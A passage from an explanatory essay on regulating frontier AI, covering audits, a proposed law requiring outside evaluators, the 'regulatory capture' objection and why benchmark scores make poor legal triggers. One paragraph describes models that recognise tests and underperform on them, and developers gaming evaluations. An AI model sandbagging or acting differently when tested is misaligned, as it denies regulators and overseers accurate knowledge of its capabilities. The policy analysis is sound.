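| White House accord | Yes, by 31 December 2026 | No, the planned standards cover internal controls |

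Checking whether a company follows its own policy is easier than testing a model, and it can expose broken promises. But an auditor who confirms that a company ran every test in its framework hasn't shown that those tests could detect a dangerous model.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stricter rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His proposed law would require frontier developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators inside their laboratories. The government would be able to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

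Under this plan, evaluators would no longer need a company's permission to examine its internal work, and their findings could lead to a legal order. The waiting period would also give them several times as long as the ten business days METR had with Claude Opus 5.5. But someone would have to decide what counts as "much stronger" or "risky", and the evaluators' thresholds for both are still vague.

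David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term usually means that established companies shape regulation to keep competitors out. The concern is reasonable, because a company of Anthropic's size can pay for permanent evaluators and withstand a delay of two or three months much more easily than a new rival can. Anthropic also works with the evaluators who would probably do the job.

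However, the plan would restrict Anthropic's own most valuable activity, and Anthropic would be among the first companies the government could stop. Congress could exempt small developers, as the state laws do through revenue thresholds. Sacks's objection is a better argument for writing such a law carefully, with evaluators the companies don't choose, than for having no outside testing.

### Why not write a score into the law?

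None of these laws and agreements sets a benchmark score that triggers a ban or a licensing requirement. A fixed score would soon be out of date. When FrontierMath came out in 2024, a legislator might have chosen 50% as a sign of extraordinary ability. GPT-5.5 would have passed that threshold on the hardest tier in June 2026, when Epoch AI corrected the benchmark, even though the model hadn't changed.

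The result also depends on who runs the test and how. A legal threshold of 80% on ARC-AGI-3 would have covered GPT-6 Astra when tested with one official harness but not with the other. Even one evaluator's scores can vary. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench, the test of browser flaws, in one July report and 24% in the other. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores for the same report were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. A company facing a costly duty would have good reason to dispute such details in court.

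A legal limit would also give developers, who normally want high scores, a reason to score just below it. They could choose a weak harness, train the model to refuse certain questions or leave a skill undeveloped until after the test. A model that recognised the test might also underperform without the developer intending it. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

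Lawmakers have mostly used training compute and revenue, rather than evaluation results, to decide which models and developers to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶. A developer can work out training compute before training starts, and unlike an evaluation score, it doesn't depend on how the model is prompted. Revenue is even easier to check, and a revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance.

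Defenders of capability triggers answer that neither number measures danger. Better methods let developers build an equally capable model with less compute each year. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's report, much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. Such extraction would also save compute. A model can also become more capable after training if its user pays for more tokens.

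A revenue threshold can miss dangerous models. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. Even if its revenue doubled in 2026, as it has every year since 2022, Z.ai would remain far below the $500 million threshold. Yet its GLM-5.2 model, which anyone can download, matched Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking.

A regulator could partly solve some of the problems with scores by using several private tests, running them itself with the best available harness, and replacing them without waiting for a new law. It could also treat a score near the limit as a reason to investigate instead of as a final answer. This would work much better than writing a score limit into a statute, but it would need a well-funded public evaluator with early access to models, and companies would still dispute the evaluator's judgments.

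The AI Act already combines a compute threshold with evaluation results. Models above the threshold are covered by default, though a developer can argue that its model shouldn't be. The European Commission can also add a model below the threshold after considering benchmarks and other evaluations, along with factors such as the number of users. This seems a sensible use of scores, because the Commission can cover a small developer whose high-scoring model falls below the threshold, while large developers don't automatically escape their duties if their models score low.
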